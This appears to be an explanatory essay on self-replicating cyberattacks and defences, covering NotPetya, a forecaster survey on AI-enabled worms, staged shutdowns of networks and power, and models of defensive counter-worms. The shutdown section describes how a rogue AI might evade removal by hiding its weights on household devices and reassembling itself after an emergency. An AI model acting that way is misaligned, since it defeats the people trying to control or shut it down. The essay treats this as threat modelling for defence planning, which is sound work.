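NotPetya, the worm that hit Ukraine and then much of the world in June 2017, nearly destroyed all the data of the shipping company Maersk. According to Halstead and Righetti, one backup of the system that controls access to Maersk's network survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline before the worm arrived. The worm could reach the company's other backups.

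Backups and spare capacity speed up regrowth, which helps only if the defender is already winning. In the example with $c = 0.5$, rebuilding at $r = 0.05$ per day raises the base's lowest point from 750 units to 814, and the base later recovers completely. With $c = 1$ and $x = 0.9$, the same rebuilding leaves the attackers with 218 units instead of 200. Restoring a computer from a backup that still has the original flaw also helps the attackers, on a smaller scale.

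Defenders should keep some copies offline. They should close the flaw, then replace the keys, and only then reconnect the restored machines. Offline copies are always somewhat out of date, and a company has to pay for spare machines even in years without an attack.

### What forecasters expect

Halstead and Righetti's study for GovAI, an AI policy research centre, is one of the few to estimate the cost of AI-enabled worms and of policies against them. It covers worms that wipe or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. The hardest part of making one is the "elite exploit", the study's term for an attack that needs no action from the victim, gives extensive control of the machine and works on very widely used software.

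The researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round in December and January. The researchers chose experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study.

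Respondents compared a world with no further AI progress to one in which an AI model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In the default scenario, anyone could download the model, and it refused no requests.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with the new capability | 41% | 15% |
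| Increase over no further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without it | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with it | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti themselves find the damage estimates without the new capability implausibly high. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, an average of under $1 billion a year since 2009. They use their own risk model, which combines the number of attackers able and willing to release such a worm with the harm it would do, to estimate that the first major worm would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in costs. The relative increase of two to five times is probably more trustworthy than any of the dollar figures, though it still comes from about 20 people's answers about a hypothetical world.

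The survey also asked about two ways of releasing such a model. One keeps it on the company's servers with safeguards against misuse. The other gives selected defenders, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, an unrestricted version four months before everyone can download it. The median expert and median superforecaster thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

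They expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and many worried that a capable group would steal the model and remove its protections. Several doubted that four months was long enough for defenders to fix so many flaws, and some argued that releasing the model afterwards would undo much of the benefit.

Anthropic has since done something like the second policy. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, initially around 150 organisations. A four-month lead may be too short for such defenders to fix everything they find, but it could still prevent the worst attacks if they use it to fix the few flaws that would let a worm spread widely.

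The survey's median forecasts for when AI would reach this capability fell between 2029 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates are conservative, and say it's hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version of Mythos would already have it. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, as Mantell and Stewart report, they would match the April preview around the end of 2026.

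### Shutting down networks and power

If an AI system had spread across many countries and nobody could remove it, governments might consider switching off the things it runs on. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. The proposed response has three levels.

| Level | Measures against a hostile AI | Main harm from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating machines, at most shutting one data centre | Local disruption |
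| Class 1 | Shutting cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | Economic damage, failing supply chains |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

Under Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb, a government should move up a level only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the next level would cause. For Class 2, that means the AI must be about to take power from humanity permanently. Decision-makers would also need to be very sure of the facts, and Gruetzemacher concedes that they may not be able to reach that certainty quickly.

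In the model, cutting the network sets $a$ to zero. Suppose defenders in the first example disconnect when they have 500 units left and face 150 attackers. If they reconnect a week later without changing anything, the fight resumes where it stopped and they lose. If they use the week to reduce $c$ to 0.5, they win with 125 units left.

Gruetzemacher also argues, without equations, that lifting the measures before removing the AI puts everyone back where they started. Removal could be very difficult, because an AI system might hide pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once the emergency is over. The surest remedy would be to replace the networks and computers, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to attempt this unless the damage was already close to existential.

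Michael Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, assessed three options with global reach that the United States might use against a rogue AI at short notice: exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area, shutting down the whole internet, and deploying specialised AI against the rogue one. According to Deep News' account of the assessment, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three is reliable, and all risk catastrophic side effects.

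The electromagnetic pulse from the nuclear explosions would hit hospitals and power grids as well as data centres, and another nuclear-armed state could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Shutting down the internet would be extremely hard because no one controls all of it, and a successful shutdown would devastate the economy. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, though it would probably keep spreading wherever the network still worked.

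These options would be less terrible if societies prepared for them. Gruetzemacher wants governments to plan for food, medicine and power during a long outage, and to give every large power station a physical off switch that nobody can bypass over a network. Much of this would also help after a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could survive it, but they might then order one too readily.

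### Should defenders release worms of their own?

A counter-replicator is a self-copying defender that hunts a self-copying attacker. It is attractive because it would grow as fast as the attacker. Somebody tried this in August 2003, when the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) describes a new worm, Welchia, that entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch.

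Welchia overloaded networks by downloading patches and searching for new machines. So many computers on large corporate networks fetched the patch at once that the traffic brought the networks down, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. The worm also disrupted the system that American embassies used to screen visa applicants, InternetNews reported in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) cited reports that three-quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps network had become unusable, and called this the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

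Hajime, which the security firm Symantec described in April 2017, behaved better. It broke into cameras and routers with default passwords, as Mirai did, and then blocked network ports that Mirai and similar worms used. It displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Kaspersky, another security firm, estimated that Hajime controlled nearly 300,000 devices. No one reported it attacking anything. But its protection disappeared when the owner restarted the device, and its unknown author could have sent it new instructions at any time.

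### The models in favour

The mathematical case begins with Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, who used the predator–prey equations with the worm as prey. A predator copies itself only after it has removed a worm, so it should stop multiplying when the worms are gone. With $A$ infected machines and $P$ predators,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = gA - hAP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = jhAP,$$

where $g$ is the worm's growth rate, $h$ is the rate at which one predator finds and removes any particular infection, and $j$ is the number of copies it makes after each removal. The worm grows until there are $g/h$ predators and shrinks after that.

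For Code Red, Toyoizumi and Kara took $g = 2$ and $h = 0.01$ per hour, with about one copy per removal. If 100 machines are infected when defenders release a single predator, the worm peaks at about 960 machines, when there are 200 predators. It then dies out, leaving about 1,570 predators. They concluded that the worms and predators together could have stayed at around 2,000, compared with the 359,000 machines that Code Red infected.

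This result depends heavily on $h$. Code Red found its victims by trying random addresses, and it grew at a rate of 2 per hour because some 360,000 machines were vulnerable. A predator searching the same way at the same speed would find any particular infected machine about 1,800 times more slowly than Toyoizumi and Kara assumed. Stopping the worm would then take 360,000 predators, one for every vulnerable machine. Their predator needs a far better way to locate infections, perhaps a shared list of addresses that have been attacking other machines.

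They also show that defenders who can release more than $g/h$ predators at the start don't need the predators to copy themselves. An organisation that can install software on all its machines can already do this.

*A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (Xu, Lu and Li, 2013) models a network in which every computer is either secure or compromised, and its neighbours can switch it from one state to the other. If attackers and defenders are equally strong, the defenders' worm cleans the whole network only if more than half the computers are secure at the start. Otherwise the defenders first have to clean machines by hand. If the defenders are clearly stronger, their worm cleans the whole network from any starting position.

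Which machines the defenders hold can matter more than how many. In some networks, a few hubs have most of the connections. When the best-connected machine has 100 times as many links as the least connected, the share of machines defenders need to win falls from 50% to as little as 11% if they hold the hubs, according to Xu and colleagues' formula, and rises to 89% if the attackers hold them. When all machines have similar numbers of links, which ones the defenders hold makes almost no difference.

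There is one more argument for counter-replicators, which the earlier equations leave out. A defender who cleans an infected computer gets a working computer back. If defenders recover every attacker they defeat, contact fighting becomes

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -a(1 - x)AD, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = a(c - x)AD.$$

With recovery, the defenders regain the whole base at $x = 1.1$ with full capture and 100 attackers, instead of losing all of it. At $x = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, they lose 25 units instead of 250. At $x = 0.9$ with full capture, the attackers still take everything. Ordinary technicians also return cleaned machines to use, but a counter-replicator could do it as fast as the attacker spreads.

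### When the defenders' copies change sides

Attackers cannot capture the counter-replicators in any of those models, although the 2007 paper *Encounter-based worms* points out that a predator worm can itself become prey. The thesis *Model-Based Analysis of Two Fighting Worms* includes worms that use backdoors their rivals have left open. When SecurityWeek covered a Japanese plan for a "good virus", one critic recalled that criminals had used hidden software that Sony BMG's music CDs installed on people's computers. The Witty worm and the Trivy attack also got in through security products.

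Only the gap between $x$ and $c$ matters, so counter-replicators can hurt the defender even if they raise $x$. As a rough example, suppose they raise $x$ from 0.9 to 1.2. If the attacker also gets a working counter-replicator out of every third machine it captures, $c$ rises from 1 to 1.33. The gap then widens from 0.1 to 0.13, which leaves the defender worse off. The new copies would also contain the means to get into the machines the defender most wanted to protect.

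After the Toronto experiment, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested in *Import AI 467* that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones, but he gave no design. The argument for such agents is that an AI worm can change its method from one machine to the next, so a fixed patch or filter won't stop it, and human defenders can't watch every machine. But the defensive agents could themselves become targets, just as HIV infects white blood cells.

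Vermeer has suggested two kinds of AI that could be used against a rogue AI. As Gruetzemacher describes them, a "hunter/killer" would track down the rogue AI and destroy it, while "digital vermin" would fill up computers so that the rogue AI had nothing to run on. The hunter/killer would probably need as much freedom as the rogue AI, so defenders would be releasing a second system they might be unable to control. Vermeer isn't sure that the vermin could compete. Gruetzemacher would save both for cleaning up after a shutdown, when they'd have more time to work.

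Supporters had a stronger case twenty years ago. *Using Predators to Combat Worms and Viruses* (2004) argued that central servers could never distribute patches fast enough during an outbreak, no matter how many a company added. Automatic updates have since solved much of that problem for ordinary computers. Owners consent to these updates, and the company that sends them can withdraw a bad one.

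Some researchers are trying to keep the benefits of self-spreading defences without losing control of them. *Botnet Defense System*, by Shingo Yamaguchi, describes a system that watches a network for hostile worms, then releases "white-hat" worms and directs them centrally. This could be reasonable on a network whose owner has agreed to it, particularly if the system limits the number of white-hat worms and each one stops working after a few hours unless the owner renews it. On the public internet, the remaining argument for releasing such worms is that nobody updates millions of cheap devices. But an internet provider can often block the attack or patch its customers' routers, as Deutsche Telekom did against Mirai, and people know whom to call if the fix goes wrong.
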